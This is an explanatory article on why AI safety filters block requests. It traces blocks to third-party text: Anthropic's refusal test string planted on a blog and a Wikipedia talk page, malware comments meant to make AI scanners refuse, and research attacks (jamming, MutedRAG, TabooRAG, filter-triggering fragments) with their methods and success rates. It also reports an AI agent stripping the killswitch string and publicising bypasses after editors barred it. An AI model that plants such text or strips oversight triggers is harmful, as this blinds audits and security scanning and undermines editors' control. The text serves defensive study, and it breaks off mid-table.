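# Tracing AI safety blocks to their source: user requests, third-party text and fair appeals

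## What does a safety filter read before it blocks a request?

AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it. The companies behind them also run safety filters, which are classifiers separate from the model that answers. A safety filter checks what goes into the model or what comes out, and can stop a response. Some filters cover hateful or sexual material and self-harm, while others cover cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A block occurs when a filter stops a request or a response, or passes it to another model.

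The user's question is often a small part of the text a safety filter checks, and strangers wrote much of the rest.

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an assistant to check a software package, ready-made code published for others to install, for security problems before she uses it. The assistant opens the files one by one. One contains a paragraph about making a weapon, written as a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the code. The developer has never opened that file, but a filter stops her request and she gets a notice instead of a security review. In June 2026, SC Media reported on malicious packages that carried this kind of text.

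### How a context comes together

A model's context is everything it can read for one response. The developer's context begins with system instructions. The company that built the assistant writes these, and she normally never sees them. The conversation so far comes next, including the model's own earlier answers. Some products add memory, which consists of notes saved from previous conversations. The context also includes files and the results of any tools the assistant uses, such as a web search or a program that opens a folder and returns its contents. A segment is any part of the context with a single immediate source, such as one user message, one web page or one source file.

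Many applications add segments through retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches an indexed collection of documents for the passages that seem closest to the user's question and pastes them into the context beside it, so that the model can answer from material that was not in its training data. The user doesn't choose the passages and may not know what is in the collection. If the developer's employer connected its assistant to a library of package documentation, the software could paste a paragraph beside her question solely because the paragraph had a high similarity score.

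All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running language models, explains how a conversation becomes that sequence. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, user or assistant. A template then joins the messages into one string and inserts special markers where each one starts or ends. The model learned these markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers, although they were built from the same base model, and their performance drops drastically with the wrong ones. The template can also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

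So the role markers in the sequence give some information about who is speaking, but a message with a single role can contain text by more than one author. Microsoft tells developers on the older version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, to place a retrieved website or email inside an ordinary message, between tags that identify it as a document. The message then has the role "user" even if it contains an email someone else wrote. If the developer forgets the tags, the role markers don't show where the user's words stop.

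### Which parts the filter covers

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, states in its help article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its checks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 review everything the model reads. That includes memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link the assistant to outside services. Anthropic warns that "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type." The same rule appears in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On any of these models, the filter can review both the comment in the package and the developer's own sentence.

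On the older Foundry, Microsoft checks the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Tagged documents can go through different checks, one for hidden instructions aimed at the model and one for whether the sources support the answer. On the current Foundry, a filter can run at four points: the user's input, the call an agent (an assistant that uses tools on its own) is about to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and run only if the customer's settings include them. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a violence check on input and output but none on tools, so tool responses aren't scanned. With settings like those, the text of a package file would reach the model unchecked. Whether third-party text can cause a block therefore depends partly on settings the user cannot inspect.

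Safety filters scan third-party text mostly because some users, unlike the developer, would use it to hide forbidden requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of an earlier Anthropic design that had separate classifiers for input and output. Testers got past it by hiding forbidden requests in long, ordinary-looking material, including code. A filter that skipped files would be even easier to get around, since the user could put the request in a file.

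An input check reads the assembled context before the model answers, and an output check reads the answer as the model produces it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt by itself, then judges the answer in small batches of tokens, each together with everything that came before. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Two is a small number to calculate a rate from, but the reasoning behind the design is sound, because an answer in coded language looks harmful only when read with the question that set up the code.

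The developer may be blocked at different moments. An input check may stop her request before the assistant writes anything. Or the assistant may start its review, reach the strange comment, quote it to flag it for her, and get cut off mid-quotation. In the second case, the assistant's own text triggered the output check, but the assistant had copied that text from a file somebody else wrote.

### A block is not a model refusal

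The model that answers can also decline a request without any filter blocking it. In a model refusal, the model processes the question and the comment, then replies that it won't help. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Google, describes the filters as a barrier against harmful output, with no direct influence on how the model behaves.

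A block by a safety filter and a refusal by the model can look much alike on the screen, and Anthropic's terms add to the confusion because it calls a stop by one of its classifiers a "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, such a stop ends the response with a code that software can detect, while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. A billing guide that Anthropic issued in June 2026 had put both under the same code. Anyone who wants to know why the developer got no answer must first find out whether the filter or the model was responsible, because the evidence differs. A filter produces a score that someone can look up if the company keeps it. After a model refusal, the evidence is the reply itself and, for those with access to the model, the model's internal computations.

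Blocks also tend to repeat. A chat application normally sends the whole conversation again with each new message, so a paragraph that caused a block is still there on the next turn. The developer might ask an innocent follow-up about the package's licence and be blocked again. Anthropic tells programmers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. It suggests that ordinary users edit the previous message before retrying, but that may not help the developer if the assistant reopens the same file.

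### Scores, thresholds and false positives

A filter's verdict starts out as a number. The cheapest classifier in the system of Cunningham and colleagues is a linear probe, which works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a value z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

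p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of −3 gives a score of about 0.05, a z of 0 gives 0.5, and a z of 3 gives about 0.95. The filter acts if the score passes a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tested a version on live traffic in which the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. The filter then uses a weighted sum of the two results (55% probe, 45% classifier) to decide.

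Each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the entire exchange. Because nobody marked which sentence made an exchange harmful, the classifier learned to score the whole and has no built-in way to identify the segment responsible for a block. The probe's training also averages z over 16 tokens at a time, because a single odd token could otherwise flag a harmless conversation, and one flag cuts off everything after it. Averaging helps much less when a code comment contains a full paragraph about weapons.

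Setting the threshold means choosing how many interruptions to accept. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would stop 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more of the requests it is meant to catch, but also more harmless ones that happen to score high. A block on a request that the provider's policy allows is a false positive. The developer's case looks like one, at least on Opus 5, where Anthropic expressly permits users to scan source code for vulnerabilities.

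The most commonly cited figure for false positives is 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on January 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system flagged. The same flag rate can include many mistakes or few. Suppose the filter flags 500 of a million requests, which is 0.05%. If 100 of the million were forbidden and the filter caught 95 of them, 405 of the flags were mistakes. If 500 were forbidden and it caught 475, only 25 were mistakes. An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how often the filter blocks people whose daily work is opening suspicious files.

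Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, and that its classifier keeps a "safety margin" of requests it blocks even though they are very probably harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. The same text in the margin can therefore be blocked one month and allowed the next.

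Other blocks happen because harmless text looks like dangerous material. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for a model now several generations old, warned that encoded strings and git commit hashes (long identifiers for saved versions of code) could set off filters meant to catch weapons-related content. Software packages contain many such strings.

The user's record can also affect whether a request is blocked. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, and OpenAI considers recent account activity when it applies extra checks to cybersecurity and biology requests. If a company records a block against the developer's account when a stranger's comment caused it, she may face stricter filtering in later conversations that have nothing to do with the package.

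### Origin, cause and intent

The developer's case raises three separate questions: where the text came from, which text caused the block, and what she wanted. The obvious account, that a stranger's text caused the block and she is innocent, combines answers to all three, but each answer needs its own evidence.

A log made when the comment entered the context could establish which file and package version it came from, and that a tool call brought it in. The log would also list every other file the assistant opened, and it would be the same if no block had followed.

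The cause of the block is harder to establish, because the weapons comment isn't the only possible trigger. The developer asked about security holes, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes a warning that benign cybersecurity work can set off the cybersecurity classifier. The package's code might also resemble malware, or be malware. Or no single segment may have been enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the context scores 0.6 without the comment and 0.85 with it, and the comment scores 0.5 in an otherwise empty conversation. The comment then pushes the score over the threshold, but only in combination with the rest of the context. To find the cause, someone has to change part of the context and compare the scores, and knowing who wrote the comment doesn't help with that.

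Evidence of what the user wanted lies in her request, in what she did before and after it, and perhaps in who she is and what she works on. Her intent could still be in doubt even with a complete record of where the text came from and proof that the comment caused the block. Somebody who wants weapons information can publish a package with the question hidden in a comment and then ask an assistant to "check" it, and the question would be logged as third-party text in a downloaded file. Conversely, a developer who finds the strange paragraph herself may paste it into the chat and ask what it is doing in her code. The whole trigger is then in her own message, although she only wants to know whether the package is safe to install.

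## Has text planted in documents blocked AI systems in practice?

Yes, and people have planted it for different reasons. One blogger wanted to keep out spam bots, and Wikipedia volunteers wanted to silence an AI agent that was writing articles without approval. Both used a test code that Anthropic had published. In June 2026, attackers put text about weapons at the top of a credential-stealing worm, much like the comment in the hypothetical developer's package. They apparently hoped AI scanners would stop before reaching the code.

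### Anthropic's test string

A safety filter can stop Claude mid-sentence. When this happened in September 2025, the application that sent the request received the text written so far and a refusal code, but no message to show the user. The application had to recognise the code and explain the stop itself. To let programmers test this without writing a request about weapons, Anthropic published a long test string in its developer documentation. Anyone who sent it as a prompt got a refusal.

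The string is meaningless, and nobody could do harm with an answer to it. It also triggered a block when it arrived in a file or a web page. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists places where a stranger could leave it for a model to read, such as support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and shared chats. The stranger could do this without access to the AI system.

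One planted string could also block every later answer in a chat, because chat applications resend the history, including any page that contained the string, to the filter with each new question. With an ordinary classifier, a different question might bring the score for the whole context back under the threshold, but the test string triggered a refusal every time, so rewording the question could not help. A user could get around this by opening a new chat. However, Frichette warns that in a product that stores and replays conversations, a single poisoned entry could break every later request until someone who runs the system removes it.

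Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by language models, put the string on every page of his site. In his tests, Claude ignored the string in an ordinary paragraph and stopped only when the page marked it as code, which may explain why the string had no effect on one commenter's websites. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page while telling the user that it was downloading the page. Aphyr expected the stored copies of his blog to take a few days to update. Until then, someone who opened the live page to find out why Claude had or hadn't stopped might see different text from what Claude had read.

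The string stopped both a spammer's bot and an ordinary reader's assistant. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on one of his pages, he got a notice that began "Chat paused. Sonnet 4.5's safety filters flagged this chat". A reader who asked the same question would have had little reason to suspect that the blog had caused the pause.

The string can also be used to avoid scrutiny. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which a model reads a submitted document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document's author hides the string in a footer, the model stops before choosing any checks, so none run, and the record can look as if the audit finished normally. Frichette notes that on a service with many customers, one customer could similarly use the string to keep a compliance bot from examining his own account. He also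 reports that the string has turned up in malware.

According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer caused a stop. Anthropic has removed the string from its current guide, and refusals now come with a category, such as cybersecurity, and a one-sentence explanation.

While the string worked, it was about as easy to identify as a trigger could be. A plain text search would find it, with no need to compare filter scores, and the user's intent hardly mattered. Even so, an AI agent's operator reportedly lost twelve hours because of it.

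### The Wikipedia talk page

In early March 2026, Tom, an AI agent built on Claude, was writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* was the first press report on it, and Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) later relayed comments that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, had made to 404 Media. Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software firm, thought that Wikipedia was missing important things and that his bot could probably do a decent job of adding them.

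Volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent admitted it was an AI. An editor then posted Anthropic's test string on the account's talk page, the public page where editors discuss a contributor's work. Another editor barred the account from editing articles. Accounts barred this way can normally still write on their own talk page, so the agent had a reason to keep reading it.

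Accounts differ on whether the string worked. Two that appeared on the agent's own blog, three days apart, don't match.

*The Refusal String Attack*, written by TomWikiAssist and dated 9 March, reports that the agent ran on a schedule and that its session ended each time it fetched the talk page. There was no error message and nothing in the output pointed to the page, so the cause could have been a timeout or a bug in the operator's code. The first clue was a set of usage-policy violations in the logs, which suggested that the agent had been doing something forbidden. Jacobs and the agent therefore removed the goal of editing Wikipedia, but the sessions kept failing.

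That first guess was nearly right, since the trigger did come from Wikipedia. But the agent's saved context still held text from earlier runs, including the string, so removing the goal didn't fix the problem and the guess looked wrong. The search took twelve hours, according to the post. Jacobs finally changed the code to replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the old context.

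The planted text was publicly visible the whole time. According to the post, whoever left it had added the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch". Wikipedia keeps a public history of who wrote what on each page, so anyone who knew to look there could have found the author in a minute or two. But Jacobs had no record linking the stopped sessions to that page.

In the second post, *The Interrogation* (12 March 2026), TomWikiAssist complains that an editor had posted the string twice and adds that this "doesn't affect my responses". The post doesn't mention the dead sessions. Gizmodo quotes it and reports that the killswitch "didn't work". AI-Radar's *The "Tom" Case* gives a third version, in which the string ended the agent's session whenever the agent fetched the page but didn't stop it permanently.

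The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an article on a blog about Wikipedia, best reconciles the conflicting accounts. According to the article, editors used the string twice. The agent fell silent the first time. Several days later it was back on the talk page answering questions, and when an editor tried the string again, nothing happened. The editor then searched the public record of changes to the agent's software and found that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts. This fits the repair that the agent described on 9 March, and it would explain why the string worked on one day and failed on another.

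On 13 March, *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* (clawtom, 2026) proposed adding a filter for the string to the public software on which the agent ran. The agent's account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, claimed there that the filter had caught the string in a live attack. A reviewer found that the filter as submitted did nothing, because it put the cleaned text in a field with the wrong name. The surrounding software ignored that field and passed the original text to the model. The agent's account corrected the mistake the next day. Jacobs's own repair, which replaced the string at a different point in the program, is more likely than this filter to have caused the second failure.

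The agent's account calls for caution. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so the blog isn't independent of him. The blog is also the only source for the twelve hours and the misleading log entries. The silent stop is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, where the company warns programmers that a refusal reaches their software as a successful response and that monitoring based only on error rates won't detect it.

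The agent protested on the talk page that the string was targeted interference with a contributor, and administrators then removed its access to that page too. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that the agent also described ways to bypass the string on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Bypassing it was easy because a program can delete a fixed string wherever it occurs. Text that a filter blocks for its apparent meaning is much harder to remove, since an attacker can word it in many ways.

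### Hades and the AI malware scanners

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that steal programmers' passwords and access keys, then use the keys to publish infected versions of the programmers' own software packages. Hades is the branch that attacked PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reports 60 infected releases of 37 packages there. Raj's (2026) report for the security firm Endor Labs, *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, describes six of those releases, which appeared within a minute of one another on 8 June 2026. These six were tools for genetics and related research, so most of the people at risk worked at universities and biotech companies.

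The malicious file in these packages is more than five million bytes long. Its first 99 lines are a comment that imitates instructions to an AI model and asks for help with biological and nuclear weapons. All the working code is on line 101. Because the text is a comment, it does not affect the theft.

The attackers haven't explained the comment, but the researchers who examined it largely agree on its purpose. Socket thinks it is meant for scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a language model. *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in OSV's open database of software vulnerabilities, gives the purpose as triggering refusals so that AI scanners skip the file.

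Malware authors had tried to influence AI scanners before. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analysed a sample containing text meant to make the model ignore its previous instructions, and found that this failed against some models. That kind of attack works only if the model follows the planted instruction, whereas the Hades comment can work even if the model ignores it, because its subject matter may cause a safety filter reading the file to stop the analysis.

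Neither Raj nor Socket names a scanner that missed Hades because of the comment. Endor Labs reported the six releases, and PyPI quarantined all of them within half an hour. Socket itself calls the trick "not a magical bypass against static detection". Static detection checks a file for known patterns and suspicious structure without running it, and doesn't need a language model. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) brought Socket's description to a wider audience but included no new test.

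The evidence that such text can stop an analysis comes from JFrog, another security company. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tested a related Shai-Hulud sample from npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript. The sample opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapons. Cohen's team gave the same file to several models in the ways people normally use them: in chatbots, through APIs (the connections that other software uses to send requests to a model), in the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine.

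| System | Result with the same malicious file |
|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot, API and Claude Code) | Blocked every time |
| Gemini, chatbot | Identified the malware |
| Gemini, API | Blocked |
| ChatGPT | Identified the planted text and the malware |
| DeepSeek | Identified the planted text and the malware |
| Qwen, on a local machine | Identified the planted text and the malware |

A programmer who pasted the file into the Gemini chatbot would have received a warning, while a company that sent it through the API would have had the answer blocked. Cohen watched Gemini generate some of the blocked answers. The model had begun to correctly point out the suspicious code, and sometimes the planted text too, when the filter replaced the unfinished analysis with a refusal.

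Cohen concludes that the results depended almost entirely on whether a filter ran before the analysis. This is convincing for Gemini and for a local model that runs without a provider's filters, but less clear for ChatGPT. OpenAI has its own safety checks, so a filter may have read the file and correctly let it through, which from outside looks the same as having no filter. If so, the scan can succeed with a filter in place, and the filter may only need to recognise that the user wants the file examined.

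The test also used only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters, so it can't show how often the attack succeeds. Controlled experiments with many texts and models are better suited to measuring that.

A person using a chatbot can see that it has refused, but a refusal in an automated scanner may go unnoticed. Suppose a company's software sends each new package to a model with the instruction to list anything malicious, and installs the package if the list is empty. A blocked request returns no list. Unless the programmer has written a separate rule for refusals, the software treats the missing list as an empty one and installs the worm. The software may not register an error, because Anthropic's system marks a refused request as succeeded when it is part of a large batch. Staff would then see a package that had apparently passed its security check,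 and might not learn otherwise until someone had used their stolen keys.

Cohen advises treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to other tools or to a person. Zscaler, a cloud security company, likewise tells its readers to escalate a file when a scanner refuses it, and never to clear the file because of the refusal. Cohen adds that text engineered to manipulate a scanner is itself a sign of malware. Finding such text is a sensible reason to look more closely at a package, but a poor reason to condemn it automatically, since a harmless package for testing safety filters might well contain similar text.

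JFrog, Socket and Endor Labs all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry that a general-purpose chatbot can't be trusted to check their software. This is a better reason to doubt how common or effective the trick is than to doubt that it exists. The infected files were real, anyone with a copy can repeat Cohen's test, and Socket played down the danger in its remark about static detection.

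The tactic spread beyond this worm. Later in 2026, ESET, an antivirus company, found a script containing a comment that asked for help with a nuclear weapon. A Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, had used the script against a target in Ukraine to download more malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group has previously passed promising targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the attackers expected the target's defences to include an AI system, but it reports no case of an AI system stopping because of the comment.

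### The same trick against antivirus software

The agent's post about its dead sessions compared Anthropic's test string with EICAR, a harmless piece of text that antivirus programs flag on purpose so that people can check that they work. Attackers had learned to turn antivirus and intrusion-detection systems against harmless data long before language models were common. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how to manipulate systems that write their own rules for blocking new worms into cutting off service to the network they were supposed to protect. In 2014, the signature of an old virus, meaning the pattern of bytes by which scanners recognise it, turned up in the Bitcoin blockchain, and Microsoft's antivirus program removed the file as malware. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) mention that incident in *Automatically Inferring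 Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* and show how to cause such false alarms deliberately. They altered known malware piece by piece and rescanned it. If a change silenced the alarm, the altered bytes were part of the signature. On average, simple combinations of bytes could approximate 38% of the signatures they recovered from four commercial products. An attacker could then email such a combination to a user of Thunderbird, a mail program that stores the text of many messages in one file, and the antivirus program might quarantine or delete the entire inbox. A similar pattern in the name of a cookie, the small record a website leaves in a browser, could block access to all of the user's cookies, forcing the user to log in to other sites again. Wressnegger and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, storing material from different senders separately. Apple Mail already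 writes each message to its own file, so a planted signature there would endanger only the message that carried it.

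## How reliably does planted text cause refusals in experiments?

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added one document per targeted question to the collection that nine AI models drew on, which made the models refuse an average of 66% of these harmless questions. An older method that stopped 75% of questions on a small model from 2024 stopped fewer than 6% on GPT-5.2. The result depends heavily on the attacker's wording and on which model reads the text. Most of these figures count refusals by the model that answers. Researchers have studied separate safety filters, like the one that stopped the hypothetical developer, much less.

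### Two conditions for success

Most of the experiments attack systems that use retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the developer's employer lets outsiders contribute to its library of package documentation, and someone wants to stop the assistant from answering questions about a certain package. The search must place the planted document among the passages that reach the model, usually five of them. The system must then refuse a harmless question that it would have answered without the document. The success rate is the product of two shares:

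success rate = (questions that bring up the document ÷ all targeted questions) × (questions refused ÷ questions that bring up the document)

If the search finds the document for 80 of 100 questions and the system refuses 40 of those 80, the rate is 40%. A document that the search finds for only 40 questions, but that causes a refusal every time, gets the same rate.

Researchers first ask the system every question without the planted document and drop the ones it fails to answer. If Li and colleagues had skipped this step, their success rate against GPT-5.2 on one dataset would have been 87.0% instead of 76.3%.

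They also count "I don't know" as a refusal, because the usual instructions for these systems tell the model to reply that way when the passages don't contain the answer. Such a reply may have nothing to do with safety, so Li and colleagues took 212 of these cases, removed the instruction and asked again. The model openly refused in 206 of them. Earlier studies didn't make this check, so in some of their successes the model may have just failed to find the answer.

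### Jamming

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) called this kind of attack "jamming" in *Machine Against the RAG*. Their attacker can add one document to the collection, edit it repeatedly, and ask the system any number of questions, but sees only the answers. The attacker doesn't need to know which model or search method the system uses, but does need to know the exact wording of the victim's question.

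The document starts with a copy of that question, so the search found it more than 97% of the time and never retrieved it for a different question. The rest is a string of 50 tokens, initially all exclamation marks. A program picks one position in the string, tries 32 random replacements there, and tests each version by asking the system the question. It keeps the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a chosen refusal, then moves to another position. After an average of 160 rounds, the string is gibberish that contains no instruction but makes the model refuse.

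Shafran and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, which draws on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, which draws on web pages collected by Bing. Success rates ranged from 28% to 73%, depending on the model, the dataset, the search method and the kind of refusal targeted.

The gibberish worked poorly on models other than the one it was made for, with a success rate of at most 19% on the other small models and at most 13% on larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the program targeted larger models directly, it stopped one of ten questions on GPT-4o and three of ten on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

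Gibberish is also easy to detect. Perplexity measures how unsure a language model is about each next token. Ordinary passages in the experiment averaged 16, which means the model was, on average, about as unsure as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. Jamming documents averaged 291. Rewording the user's question also cut the success rate to 16% or less.

Two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in documents had opposite effects on jamming. On Llama-7B, StruQ raised jamming's success rate from 60% to 80%, while SecAlign cut it to 15%. The test used only 20 questions, but it suggests that a defence against planted instructions may not work against planted text that contains no instructions.

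Shafran and colleagues also argue that models with higher safety scores are easier to jam, because the scores partly measure reluctance to answer. This is plausible, but the supporting comparison covers only three models, and rankings from other safety tests didn't match vulnerability to jamming.

### Short strings against a safety filter

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) attacked safety filters directly, mainly targeting three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's series of classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. They planted text in a prompt template, the standard wording an application adds to every message a user sends. An attacker could change the template by exploiting a flaw in the application or by persuading people to download a bad one.

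The strongest version of the attack requires access to the filter's internal parameters. A program starts with an openly harmful request, then replaces and deletes tokens. It favours versions that are shorter and less similar in meaning to the original but that the filter still flags. The resulting text is about 30 characters long and means little to a person.

Zhang and colleagues added these fragments to harmless general questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises, and counted how many the filter flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.4% of prompts when the fragment used ordinary English words and came at the end. Newer versions of the filter did worse. When the fragment was at a random point in the prompt, the first Llama Guard flagged 53.5% of prompts, the second 79.6% and the third 83.5%.

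An attacker who could only send requests and read the results still got Llama Guard 3 to flag 85.1% of prompts, but got GPT-4o, an answering model, to refuse only 15.5%. Fragments made for Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to refuse 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning makes GPT-4o more resistant, which is doubtful because GPT-4o isn't one of the models built to reason at length before answering.

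Researchers also tried poisoning the training data, which requires far more access than planting a document. After extra training on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless prompts containing an innocent-looking trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

These are the most direct measurements of how easily an attacker can cause false positives in a separate filter, but they don't fully apply to a file in a software package. The fragments worked best at the end of short prompts. A comment in a package is usually in the middle of a long context, where a 30-character fragment would probably be less effective. But a file can hold much longer text, such as the comment about weapons in the Hades worm.

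Two existing defences reduced the attack's success, but they left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagging more than 10% of harmless ones. One of them randomly alters the prompt before the filter reads it. The altered template's text reaches the filter as part of the user's message, so anyone tracing a block through a log that recorded only roles would wrongly attribute that text to the user.

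### MutedRAG and its decline

Later in April, *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) presented MutedRAG, a simpler method that also uses planted documents. Each document again opens with a copy of the user's question, followed by an instruction to forget the question and answer a plainly harmful request, taken from a public list of 100. If the model turns to the harmful request, it refuses, so a user who asked about a film, for example, gets a refusal.

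This attacker can add documents but can't see the rest of the collection or send questions to the model. Suo and colleagues tested eight models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, on Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The attack's success rate was 65% to 97% on HotpotQA, 25% to 69% on Natural Questions and 25% to 65% on MS-MARCO. GPT-4 refused 79% of the HotpotQA questions but about a quarter of those in each of the other two sets.

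An attacker who knows how the search works can use one document against several similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 documents were enough to target 4,232 questions, and GPT-3.5 refused to answer 92% of those questions.

MutedRAG works only if the model obeys an instruction in a document, and developers have since trained their models not to. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on Natural Questions, it stopped Llama-3-8B from answering 74.8% of questions and GPT-5.2 from answering 5.6%. Model size can't fully explain the difference, because the rate was only 8.7% on Ministral-3-8B, a newer model about as small as Llama-3-8B. The search found the planted document for 94% of the questions put to GPT-5.2, and the model answered nearly all of them anyway, so failed searches don't explain its low rate.

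Forbidden requests in documents can still cause blocks even when a good answering model would ignore them. A separate filter may stop the response first, as happened with Claude in Cohen's malware test.

### TabooRAG

Li and colleagues planted documents that contain no instruction to refuse. Their method, TabooRAG, makes a harmless question look like one that a careful assistant should decline. The planted document reads like an encyclopedia entry or a legal notice about the topic of the question, and it describes an invented risk. The risk may be physical harm, prejudice against a group, or a legal problem such as a breach of privacy. For a question about which tea brands are safe, the document described investigations into contaminated tea, so that recommending a brand would look like dangerous reassurance.

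The attacker never contacts the target system and builds a substitute for it instead:

1. A language model, GPT-5.2 by default, writes a set of competing passages, some of which contain the answer to the question.
2. The same model writes a candidate document. It invents specific details, such as dates and case files, to make the risk credible.
3. A search program ranks the candidate against the competing passages. The candidate fails if three or more of them rank higher.
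4. A stand-in model, usually DeepSeek-V3.2, receives the question and all the passages. If it answers, the writing model learns why the attempt failed and tries again.

The writing model also keeps a library of approaches that worked and reuses them on similar questions. Without the library, the success rate against GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. The process takes about nine model calls per question, while jamming took almost 4,000 in the same comparison.

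### Why the same document works on different models

A document that TabooRAG develops on one model often causes refusals in others. Documents developed on Llama-3-8B caused GPT-5.2 to refuse 83.3% of questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse similar categories of request, so a risk that makes one model cautious is likely to make others cautious too.

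They tested this by checking whether documents that worked on one model also worked on its rivals, and found only partial overlap. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also tried to predict a model's result from the results of models in other families. Given one document that had worked on the model and one that hadn't, the prediction ranked the one that had worked higher about 80% of the time.

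Models may agree because they had similar safety training, or because some invented risks are more convincing than others and some questions are easier to make look dangerous. Li and colleagues found that the overlap remained after they controlled for the words and short phrases in each text, but those don't measure how persuasive a document is.

They also examined the activations of five open models. For each model, they worked out a direction that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers, then measured how far a new context lay along it:

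score = (h − h₀) · v

Here h is the model's activation at the last token, h₀ is the average activation for neutral prompts, and v is the refusal direction. Scores shifted towards refusal in all five models when the context contained TabooRAG documents. With MutedRAG and jamming documents, scores on the more capable models moved back towards those of harmless prompts. This fits the decline in MutedRAG's success and suggests that TabooRAG acts on the answering model's own tendency to refuse.

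### Results and defences

Li and colleagues tested nine models: Llama-3-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, three Qwen models, two DeepSeek models and GPT-5.2. They used 200 questions from each of the three datasets. Before any filtering, the attack's success rate ranged from 46.0% for Qwen3-32B on MS-MARCO to 94.5% for GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA.

They then screened new documents with Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that detects planted instructions. TabooRAG's average fell only from 66.2% to 62.1%. The best rival method for each combination of model and dataset averaged 37.1%. One rival, which combines a safety warning with an instruction to refuse, stopped up to 99% of HotpotQA questions before the screening and fewer than 8% afterwards.

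The next table gives TabooRAG's success against GPT-5.2 under each defence that Li and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
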